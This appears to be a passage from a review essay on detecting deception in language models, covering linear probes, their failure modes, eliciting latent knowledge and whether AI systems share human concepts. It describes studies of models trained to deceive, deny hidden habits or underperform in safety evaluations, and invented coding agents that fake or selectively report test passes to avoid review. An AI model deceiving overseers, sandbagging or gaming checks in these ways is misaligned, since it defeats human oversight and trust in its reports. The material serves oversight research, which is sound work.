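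This undermines a common way of labelling lies, which is to ask a model a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure, and call the second answer a lie if it differs from the first. The method works only if the pressure doesn't change what the model believes.

### Whether models have beliefs

Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it does. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them can often guess the third. Most people know roughly what a dog wants, for example, and can infer from its behaviour whether it thinks there is food on the table. A language model's beliefs are harder to infer because the observer is also unsure of its goals, and its beliefs shift with the prompt. An ordinary chatbot also does little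 except talk, so there are few actions to compare with its words.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reject the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but needs beliefs about companies to make one. Keeping track of what is true might similarly help a model predict text. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also answer several arguments that language models can't represent the world, including the claim that they rely entirely on memorisation and shallow shortcuts.

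Even if models have beliefs, a probe may not find them. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on simple true and false statements, using the activations of LLaMA 30B. A probe on the model's last layer correctly classified 83% of the scientific facts in a test set, but only 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and some negated statements on another topic to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53%.

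More negations might fix that fault, but others would remain. Researchers can only train on statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that had learned "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" instead of "true" would do well in the test, then fail on the disputed claims for which overseers most need it. Balanced data can't fully solve this nuisance-attribute problem, because nobody can label the examples that would separate truth from these substitutes.

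Accuracy wouldn't prove that a probe reads a model's beliefs either. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing the uncle's tips. All of the information comes from the uncle, but the predictions are the opposite of what he believes. Information that a probe extracts counts as the model's belief only if the model also uses it.

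### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these difficulties, and think that each helps but leaves the main problem in place.

One option is to look for statements the model knows are false instead of deceptive intent. Researchers can produce examples of these more easily, and a model that can deceive strategically must be able to make such statements. But the earlier problems also apply here. A model may have learned a false sentence by rote or changed its belief in response to the prompt, and it's unclear whether lines in a story count as falsehoods.

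Researchers can also take their labels from a model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is hard to dispute. But any deception the model plans without writing it down gets labelled "honest". A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise talk about deception instead of deception itself, and a test set labelled the same way won't reveal the mistake. More capable models may be able to plan a deception without writing out the steps, or may learn to disguise the steps they write.

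A third approach is to train a model to have a particular belief, so that researchers know when it is lying. But ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and may teach it an automatic response instead of a belief. Another technique trains the model on documents from an invented world in which some claim is true. This doesn't always work, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to check what the model believes. They can't simply ask the model if they have also trained it to hide the belief.

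Studying deception where it arises naturally would avoid artificial role-play. Agents that use tools leave a record of their actions, which can contradict what they say. But real incidents have more possible explanations than laboratory ones, and Smith and colleagues thought in 2025 that models might not yet deceive strategically outside the laboratory. There is now more to study, because *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute about a model that manipulated real people to advance its objectives.

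Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, and the other used simple role-plays. The test scenarios were more realistic, and included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%, but called the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found that the released code didn't set the alarm threshold as the paper described. When they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

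Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether such probes detect strategic deception without examples that everyone accepts as strategic. They don't claim that the probes will fail to detect it. A developer would want evidence from such tests before pausing a deployment because of a probe's alarm.

### Three replacements for the word

An overseer could replace "deception" with something easier to label, such as a narrower type of deception (fabrication, for example), a statement the model believes to be false, or an act described without reference to the model's mind. Here is how these options would apply to four invented coding agents.

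| What the agent did | Strategic deception | Fabrication | Says what it believes false | Reported a test as passed that was not run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistook yesterday's log for today's and reported a pass | no | no | no | yes |
| Ended the job with "all tests pass", as it always does, without running any | no | yes | unclear | yes |
| Skipped a test it expected to fail and invented a pass, to avoid a review | yes | yes | yes | yes |
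| Ran only the tests it expected to pass and wrote "every test I ran passed", to avoid a review | yes | no | no | no |

None of the replacements matches the original concept. The description of the act is the only column that someone could fill in from the log and the report alone, but it also covers an honest mistake. All three replacements miss the last agent, which deceived its user with a true statement.

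### Narrower types of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) divided deception into 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies. They wrote a pair of instructions for each type. For "pressure", for example, the dishonest instruction was to give the more convenient answer even if it wasn't accurate, and the honest one was to tell the truth even when it was inconvenient. They fed Gemma 2 9B the same simple facts under both instructions and trained a probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They excluded the last five tokens of each fact from the probe's input, so it couldn't rely on whether the finished sentence was true. The baseline probe used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' broad contrast between an honest and a deceptive person making statements about the world.

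To see which choices affect such a probe's performance, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71%. The layer's small share may reflect the narrow range tested, since they tried only three layers of Gemma. Still, the result shows that the wording of the concept can matter far more than the material used to illustrate it.

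They then tested the probes on ten deception datasets. The baseline had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen with a small validation sample, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 types separately for each dataset gave 0.797. The gains were very uneven.

| Dataset | Baseline | Best type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
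| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The 0.797 is an upper limit on the score someone could get by choosing among these probes, because the researchers chose each winner after seeing its score on the test data. An operator has to choose before the deception happens. Choosing afterwards also favors probes that scored well by luck. If 16 probes guessed randomly and independently on the smallest dataset, which has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, the best one's AUROC would be about 0.64 on average. But luck doesn't fully explain the results, because when Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the winner on one half also came first on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

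They also tested the probes when the type is known in advance, by having a language model generate a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 datasets. It was among the top three probes on eight, compared with about three expected from random rankings. So narrower types do help, but a probe for another type often does better than the matching one. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave such similar scores (average correlation 0.85) that they seem to detect much the same thing.

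Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent, but the Boeing example in their paper suggests that a probe can easily detect something else. The model played a spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The probe for overt lies correctly scored the answer as honest, but the baseline probe flagged it as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the baseline probe may have reacted to the model departing from what its role required.

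All the training examples came from models under instruction, but overseers worry about deception that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed condition, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous condition, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and an LLM judge labelled what the model did. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, averaged over honest and deceptive responses. Probes trained on instructed deception were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception.

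Classifying responses as fabrications, omissions or honest was much harder. A probe trained on instructed examples recognised nearly all the honest responses, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous examples recognised 93% of the fabrications and 77% of the omissions. One possible reason for the gap is that the instructed examples were labelled according to their prompts, so a probe could succeed on them by detecting the instruction.

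Specific types of deception, such as fabrication and omission, should be easier for people to label than "deception" as a whole, since an annotator can often check a fabrication against the facts. Luikham labelled 120 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on 85% of them for fabrication and 82% for omission, but the evidence is thin because there is no comparable figure for "deception". The judge sometimes counted a response as an omission because it left out details the user didn't need. It also tended to assume, wrongly, that a response couldn't be both a fabrication and an omission, as Cisco's annotators did with harassment and hate speech. Monitoring only certain types also leaves others uncovered. Luikham had planned to study distortion too, but had trouble getting the model to produce it spontaneously.

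### "Says what it believes false"

Replacing "deception" with "says what it believes false" means an annotator no longer has to decide whether a model wanted to mislead anyone. The annotator still needs to know what the model believed, and Cooney and colleagues show how much work that takes.

Researchers trained 13 models with hidden habits, such as fabricating citations or assuming that the user is a woman, and trained them to deny the habits when asked. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. To check that some of these beliefs were more than memorised sentences, they set new tasks that depended on them. For instance, a model that had learned to treat users as female had to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief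 in 78% of such tests, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%.

Cooney and colleagues admit that this is partly circular. To prove that a model is lying, they need a way to find out what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detector. Their test can therefore include only lies that at least one method can already detect.

Even on these lies, most detectors did badly. Their scores are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The instruction-based probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.52 on the trained lies. A probe that reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An LLM judge that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the model's belief, which gave the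 judge an advantage.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by specifying whose belief counts. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. A model told to play a flat-earther therefore lies when it says the Earth is flat, even if the character sincerely believes it. This definition makes labelling much easier, because a researcher can ask the question several times under the assistant's usual instructions and compare the answers. They justify it on safety grounds, because users see the same false statement whatever the reason for it.

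Researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models acting as ordinary assistants and in 15 roles, including an astrologer and a medieval physician. Existing probes often separated the true answers from the false ones, but they could do so by recognising the role in the instructions. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer under the same role, the AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Another test partly explains this. The researchers told the model to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, then supplied a wrong answer in square brackets and a right one in round brackets. All but one of the existing probes usually ranked the wrong answer, which followed the instruction, as more truthful. Those probes had learned to detect compliance with instructions, which usually accompanies honesty in training data.

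A new probe, trained partly on cases where the instructions required a false answer, scored 0.98 when both answers were given under the same role. This is a strong result for simple facts, and it shows that a clearer definition can lead to better training examples. It doesn't show that the probe would detect a model lying about its own plans, for which researchers have no answer key.

The definition does not distinguish lies from fiction. A model that plays a wizard and describes a spell gets the same label as one that invents a medical fact, so an operator whose users enjoy fiction would need to exclude fiction or accept many useless alarms. The definition also leaves out misleading truths. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some language models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. An overseer might catch these deceptions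 by asking direct follow-up questions and using a falsehood detector to check the answers for lies, as Smith and colleagues suggest. In the coding example, the overseer would ask whether the agent had run every test.

### Describing the act

A monitor can check whether an agent reported a test as passed without running it by comparing the agent's report with the log of what it did. This requires no theory of belief. People generally agree less about categories that relate two things, but here both the report and the agent's actions are on record. A short ruling can settle borderline cases, such as a test that crashed halfway. LLM judges have already matched people well on one question of this kind, whether a coding agent had read the right files.

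An overseer can also restate other worries about deception as acts to check for. For example, it can check whether a cited source exists. To catch a model that behaves well only under observation, it can run the same task with and without signs that the task is a test, and record whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues think that specifying concrete things to detect in current models may be far more tractable than building a detector for strategic deception, though they point out that these things are a different target.

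The main drawback is that the monitor can miss acts nobody thought of in advance. MASK, for example, checks each response against a single chosen fact. In one scenario, a model works for a church whose staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model said yes, then invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and about a pest-control firm. MASK scored the response as honest because the model had admitted the one fact being checked. An LLM judge that looked for lies anywhere in the conversation flagged it.

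Knowing only what an agent did also gives overseers little basis for deciding what to do next. The agent that misread yesterday's log may need a clearer file name, while the one that made up a passing result to avoid a review may need much closer supervision on every task, including those without tests.

### What the word "deception" adds

The best argument for keeping the mental-state word is that it helps predict what an agent will do in untested situations. If an agent faked a result because it wanted to avoid review, it will probably look for other ways to avoid review, possibly including some that aren't on any list of acts. Cooney and colleagues argue similarly that a single dangerous action may be a mistake that won't recur, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal is a reason to expect more harm. They add that the most dangerous plans may require a model to be aware of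 its goal across many conversations, and a belief detector could look for that awareness.

Some evidence also suggests that the broad word "deception" corresponds to something inside models. Luikham found that the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were partly aligned, with cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where unrelated directions would have cosines close to zero. Subtracting the direction learned from instructed fabrication turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest responses, compared with 35% for random directions, although there were few spontaneous fabrications to test. But a pattern in behaviour doesn't have to correspond to a single internal signal. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. The program may find each attack by searching through moves, without containing anything that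 represents that kind of attack.

How reliable a detector must be depends on what an overseer wants to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can help auditors alongside other tools, from a strong hope, that they can support statements such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% probability". They consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods. A probe that reacts to general misbehaviour would still be useful for the weak hope.

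For now, "deception" makes more sense as a conclusion people reach after an investigation than as a label a monitor assigns to each conversation. The monitor can report that the agent claimed a test passed when it never ran the test. An investigator can then repeat the job many times, telling the agent in half of the runs that the user will read the log and in the other half that nobody will check it. If the agent invents passes only when told nobody will check, a simple mistake is an unlikely explanation. The agent could still be reacting to a phrase it learned in training, so the investigator should also vary the wording used to tell it whether someone will check.

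## Judging whether an AI system shares our concepts

An investigator who tells an agent that nobody will check the log assumes that the agent has something like our concepts of a person, a log and a check. That is a reasonable assumption for today's language models, which learned from human writing. But training rewards a system for its results, whatever categories it uses to get them. A more capable system might use categories that match human concepts poorly, and a monitor that looks for a human concept inside it would then rely on an untested mapping between the two.

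### Counting the objects in a bag

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, illustrates the problem with the example of a person who asks an AI system how many objects are in a bag. The question makes sense to the person, who thinks of the world as made of solid objects. But the system models matter as small parts that can join or drift apart, and nothing in its model corresponds to "an object". To answer, it needs a rule that translates states of its own model into states of the person's.

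Many rules would fit the usual bags. Here are two invented ones.

| Contents | Count of parts that move together | Count of pieces of unbroken material | What people say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three marbles | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two magnets stuck together | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A chain with 20 links | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Two chocolates melted into a lump | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

If the trainers use only marbles and coins, both rules get every answer right, and the trainers can't tell which one the system has learned. Adding magnets to the training data would rule out the first rule, but the second would still fail on the chain. The chocolates have no agreed answer to translate into, because our concept of an object doesn't settle the case.

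A correct translation can also leave out something important. Suppose Alice is sick, and the system's model includes bacteria, but the person it reports to has only the concept "sick". Whatever the system works out about the bacteria, the person hears only that Alice is sick, and the course of her illness looks random. Christiano came to think that this kind of loss is probably tolerable, because events we can't describe matter only if they have effects we can describe, such as Alice's cough. This is somewhat reassuring for an overseer, provided the effects appear early enough to act on.

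### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center posed the problem of how to get a system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, which it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

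Training could produce one of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that tracks the diamond and translates its content into words. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and outputs that conclusion.

| What happens | Where the predictor's model puts the diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching the footage |
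| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Elsewhere | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photo of it in front of the camera | Elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters agree whenever the footage leads people to the right answer, and people can supply correct labels only in those cases. Adding cases like the third would penalise the translator for answering correctly, because the person would mistakenly label them "yes".

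Christiano also worried that training might favour the simulator because it is simpler. The translator needs a rule that connects the predictor's whole model to ours, like the rule for the bag but far larger. The simulator needs only a model of how people draw conclusions from footage, and a capable predictor may already contain one. Extra cameras would catch more thieves, but the simulator can predict what people would conclude from ten cameras just as well as from one.

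A probe trained on human labels is a simple kind of reporter. If a team trains a sabotage probe on code changes that reviewers recognised as sabotage, the probe may learn to detect what looks like sabotage to a reviewer. It would then miss the sabotage that reviewers don't recognise, which is what the team most needs it to catch.

### Goals written in an outdated ontology

Even a good translation can stop working when the system's model of the world changes. Peter de Blanc described this problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Suppose a cleaning robot models a house as a list of rooms, and its goal is to maximize the number of clean rooms. It then switches to a more accurate map of surfaces and open spaces, where the kitchen runs into the dining area without a wall. The new map has no rooms, so the goal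 no longer refers to anything in it.

De Blanc's suggestion was to link each state of the new model to states of the old one, choosing the links so that the robot's actions have effects that are as similar as possible in both. The value of a new state s′ is then an average over the old states:

U(s′) = Σ P(s | s′) × U(s)

If an open-plan floor with some crumbs at one end corresponds to "two clean rooms" with probability 0.3 and "one clean room" with probability 0.7, its value is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The method gives the robot a usable goal but doesn't account for why anyone wanted clean rooms. If the owners care about hygiene where they cook, they would want to know which end has the crumbs.

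Realigning an old probe to an updated model is a similar repair. It can succeed only if the new model still represents the distinction that the probe detected in the old one.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed the most detailed argument that these problems may be manageable. His natural abstraction hypothesis, explained in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from the observation that few of a system's details matter far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth suggests that everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that very different minds will learn roughly the same summaries because the same information is useful to all of them.

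He splits the hypothesis into three claims and proposes an experiment for each. The first is that a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold all the information about it that is relevant far away, which researchers could check in detailed physical simulations. The second is that these summaries match human concepts, so the same simulations should yield categories people recognise. The third is that many kinds of mind learn these summaries. To test this, researchers would train different systems in an environment whose useful summaries they already know, then look for those summaries inside the systems.

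Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations using hidden quantities of their own, called latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

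- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from either observation alone: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ.

For example, you can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in any small region. Once you know the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in a distant region.

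If Λ is natural, Bob's latent variables determine it, whatever those variables are. Each observation reveals Λ, so Λ is information that the two observations share. Bob's variables account for everything the observations share, so they must contain Λ. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each observation determines Λ by itself, because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable.

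The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results are nearly always the same, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

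This result guarantees that a translation exists, but it doesn't show how to find the translation or how long computing it would take. It also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations, whereas people mainly want to consult an AI system about things it predicts better than they do.

Many oversight concepts may not meet the conditions either. If the two observations are the first and second halves of a long exchange of messages, the language they are written in is redundant, because you can usually identify it from either half. But it doesn't mediate, because the topic also connects the halves. Harassment can also fail the redundancy condition. Thirty friendly messages may count as harassment only because of a request to stop, and if that request is in the first half, the second half looks innocent. Dividing the evidence differently might work better.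 A concept that fails the conditions may still have a translation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

The theorem is also only one way to make the hypothesis precise. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, separates the general claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of them. The general claim could be true even if the mathematics describes few of the concepts people care about.

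### Convergence between models

Researchers have looked for such convergence by comparing neural networks with each other. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of the world as they improve, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

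Part of the evidence comes from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions using a language model, then measure how much the two lists of ten overlap. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this with one pair of models in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The lists had 1.35 items in common on average (a score of 0.135), compared with about 0.1 items expected by chance.

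When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, the score for agreement between the vision and language models fell to 0.008. Both models may match a car with the only other car in a small collection. With more pictures to choose from, the vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall isn't just a result of having more candidates. The score for text and images stayed stable when the lists of closest matches grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

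A similar pattern appeared with 1,000 categories of photographs. Agreement between text and image models was 83–92% as high as agreement between two vision models on a measure that mostly reflects the broadest divisions, but only 51–58% as high on one that ranks every pair of photographs by similarity. But within single categories the figure was 77–85%, so the models do share some of the finer ordering.

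Two other papers from 2026 are more favourable to convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance effects that grow with model size. Little sign of overall convergence remained, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues respond that ten neighbours out of about 1,000 is still a coarse test. They also found that, when strength was measured by reasoning tests, stronger language models had stopped becoming more similar to vision models. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but text and image models still agree far less with each other than models of the same kind do.

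Comparisons between language models may be the most relevant for oversight. Six of them ordered descriptions of photographs within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that reads a concept from one language model therefore has a good chance of finding something similar in another. But those models learned from much the same human writing, and even the image models learned from photographs that people chose to take. Their agreement could come from the structure of the world or from the human data they share, and distinguishing the two would require systems trained on other kinds of data.

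### Predicting people and reasoning with their concepts

The best reason to expect human concepts inside a language model is that the model predicts human text, and this reason doesn't depend on natural abstractions. The model has to predict what people will call harassment, which comments moderators will remove, and how people will protest when their comments are removed. It could hardly do this well without some representation of how people use the word "harassment".

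Leo Gao accepts this argument in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, but thinks it supports less than people hope. People decide whether something is a tree by a process that a good fake can fool. To predict what people will say, a model has to represent that process, including its mistakes. Representing whether the thing really is a tree helps less with predicting text, especially where no person could tell. The model may therefore use our concept of a tree to predict what we say and something quite different to plan its own actions.

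An extreme version is an AI system that simulates the whole world at the level of quantum fields. It could pass a biology exam by simulating the examiner and giving the answers the examiner would mark as correct. In a sense its model would contain the examiner's concept of a tree, but none of its own reasoning would use that concept. No real system could do that much computation, which is a point in Wentworth's favour. A system with limited computing power needs compact summaries, and using one summary of trees for everything may be more efficient than keeping a separate one for talking to people.

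Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that whether an AI shares a human concept will depend on the concept. In a comment on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an advanced AI. He expects larger differences for concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. He puts human values in the same group. Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AIs having alien concepts, and thinks most hopes for aligning AI would fail in that case.

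If Yudkowsky is right, an AI system may not share many of the concepts in a vocabulary, since words like "offensive" and "manipulative" depend on human reactions. For some purposes, though, predicting those reactions is enough. Whether a message is harassment depends largely on what well-informed people would say about it, so a monitor can detect harassment by predicting their verdict. But whether someone has tampered with a camera is a fact that people can get wrong, and a system that can only predict their judgments will repeat their mistakes.

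### Category membership and typicality in language models

Direct comparisons between people and language models give different results for membership and typicality. Shani and colleagues grouped everyday items using models' representations of them, then scored how well the groups matched human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 using the input layer alone and about 0.55 using each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. In one model they tracked during training, the score reached about 0.45 within the first fifth of the training steps. So a model doesn't need to be large or fully trained to recover broad categories like "fruit" and "furniture".

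In the models, the similarity between an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", mostly correlated weakly with people's typicality ratings. The highest correlation the paper highlights was 0.38, for BERT. The deeper layers that best separated categories did even worse on typicality than the input layer. People also disagree with each other about typicality, but not this much. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.45, as in Yeh and Barsalou's study, one person's ratings should correlate with a large group's average at about √0.45, or 0.67.

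The models may still have a sense of what is typical despite their low correlations, because similarity scores can reflect other things. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) points out that a word's frequency, capitalization and tokenization can all affect how a model represents it. Plisiecki suggests checking whether a measure rates two phrasings of the same meaning as more similar than two strings that look alike but mean different things. A team should run this check before comparing a model's concept of harassment with the annotators' concept.

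Asking models directly avoids this problem, but agreement is limited here too. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared judgments by people and by 28 language model configurations of whether everyday events are typical. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning agreed with people at a kappa above 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and atypical ones (0.51). The fair baseline for these figures is the kappa between two people judging the same events.

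Models do better on broader distinctions. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the internal activity of language models separates possible, impossible and nonsensical events more reliably than earlier work had suggested. This fits Shani and colleagues' results, where agreement is good on coarse categories and weaker on the order of things within them. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern between text and images.

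Evidence about a concept's boundaries is harder to interpret because people disagree about them. A model can't match everyone on whether a parachute is a vehicle, for example. A better test is whether the model becomes less certain about the items that divide people. Shani and colleagues' sorting can't show this because it puts each item in exactly one group. Most borderline cases of harassment also depend on where a boundary lies, so a model's high score for sorting fruit from furniture is little evidence of how it would handle them.

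Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two numbers, and a lower total means more efficient compression. The first is the number of bits it takes to identify an item's group, which is 1 bit for eight items in two groups of four. The second is how spread out the items in each group are. The models' groups had lower totals than the human categories, which the researchers take as a sign that people give up efficiency to keep useful nuance.

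That comparison probably favours the models, because the program that made their groups was designed to minimise the spread within each group, which is the second cost. Human categories have to serve other purposes, such as explaining and planning, so it would be surprising if they did as well on that measure.

### Concept frustration

All of these studies examine how well a model's categories match ours. An overseer also needs to know whether the human list is missing an important category. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect a missing category from the contradictions it causes among the concepts already on the list.

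Suppose a traveller thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But if the traveller descends into the ocean, they get closer to both. The contradiction disappears once the traveller adds a third concept, depth.

To find such cases, the researchers compare three directions in a model's activations. Two come from known human concepts, and a sparse autoencoder finds the third without using human labels. Let Z be the similarity between the two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the third direction. The concepts are "frustrated" if

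sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Suppose "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment" have a similarity of −0.6, while an unnamed direction has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to them. The product of those last two similarities is positive (0.2), although the similarity between the two sentiments is negative. This mismatch is called frustration, and the size of the product measures its strength. The unnamed direction might represent emotional intensity, since furious and ecstatic reviews are both intense.

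The measure counts similarity only along directions that affect a classifier's decisions on uncertain cases. Ordinary similarity, which counts every direction equally, didn't detect frustration reliably.

Parisini and colleagues first tested the idea on 600 artificial datasets. Concept bottleneck models, which have to reason through the known human concepts, became less accurate when the missing concept contradicted the known ones. A network free to use any information was no less accurate in that case than when the missing concept reinforced the known ones.

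The researchers then used two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. For sarcasm, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden concept was intensity. In both tasks, frustration between the known concepts fell when they added the hidden concept to the model's list.

This result is promising but weak. The p-value was 0.0488, barely under the usual limit of 0.05, and it came from ten overlapping splits of the same data. The researchers knew in advance which concept was missing, and had chosen it because it conflicted with the other two, so they haven't shown that the method can find a missing concept nobody has thought of. Even if it could, an overseer would get an unnamed direction and still have to work out what it stood for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for such concepts.

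### Tests that could tell the two sides apart

Most existing comparisons use ordinary cases, where agreement is expected whether or not the system shares our concepts. For example, a system that shares our concept of a tree will call an oak a tree, and so will one that only predicts what people say. Other tests could distinguish the two systems.

| Test | If the system reasons with our concept | If it uses the concept only to predict people |
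| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cases | It matches human labels | It matches human labels |
| Cases where people were fooled and later learned the truth | It matches what they learned | It matches their first, mistaken answer |
| Researchers change the concept's direction in the activations | Its own plans change | Only its forecasts of what people will say change |

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the third test. The experiment uses general statements such as "birds fly", which people accept even though some birds don't. The paper warns that a model can agree with people but reach its judgements differently, so the researchers shift the model's internal states along directions that represent the factors behind human judgements, and check whether its judgements change as predicted. To apply this to oversight, a team would have to check the system's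 actions as well as its answers. If shifting a direction for "user consent" changes an agent's answers about consent but never changes which files it deletes, the agent probably isn't using that concept to decide what to delete.

In the longer term, it would also strongly support Wentworth's view if systems that learned from physical simulations, with no human text or photographs, still developed categories we recognise. Yudkowsky's and Gao's views would gain support if systems agreed with people less on fine distinctions as they became more capable. Gao expects this to happen, particularly once systems surpass people.

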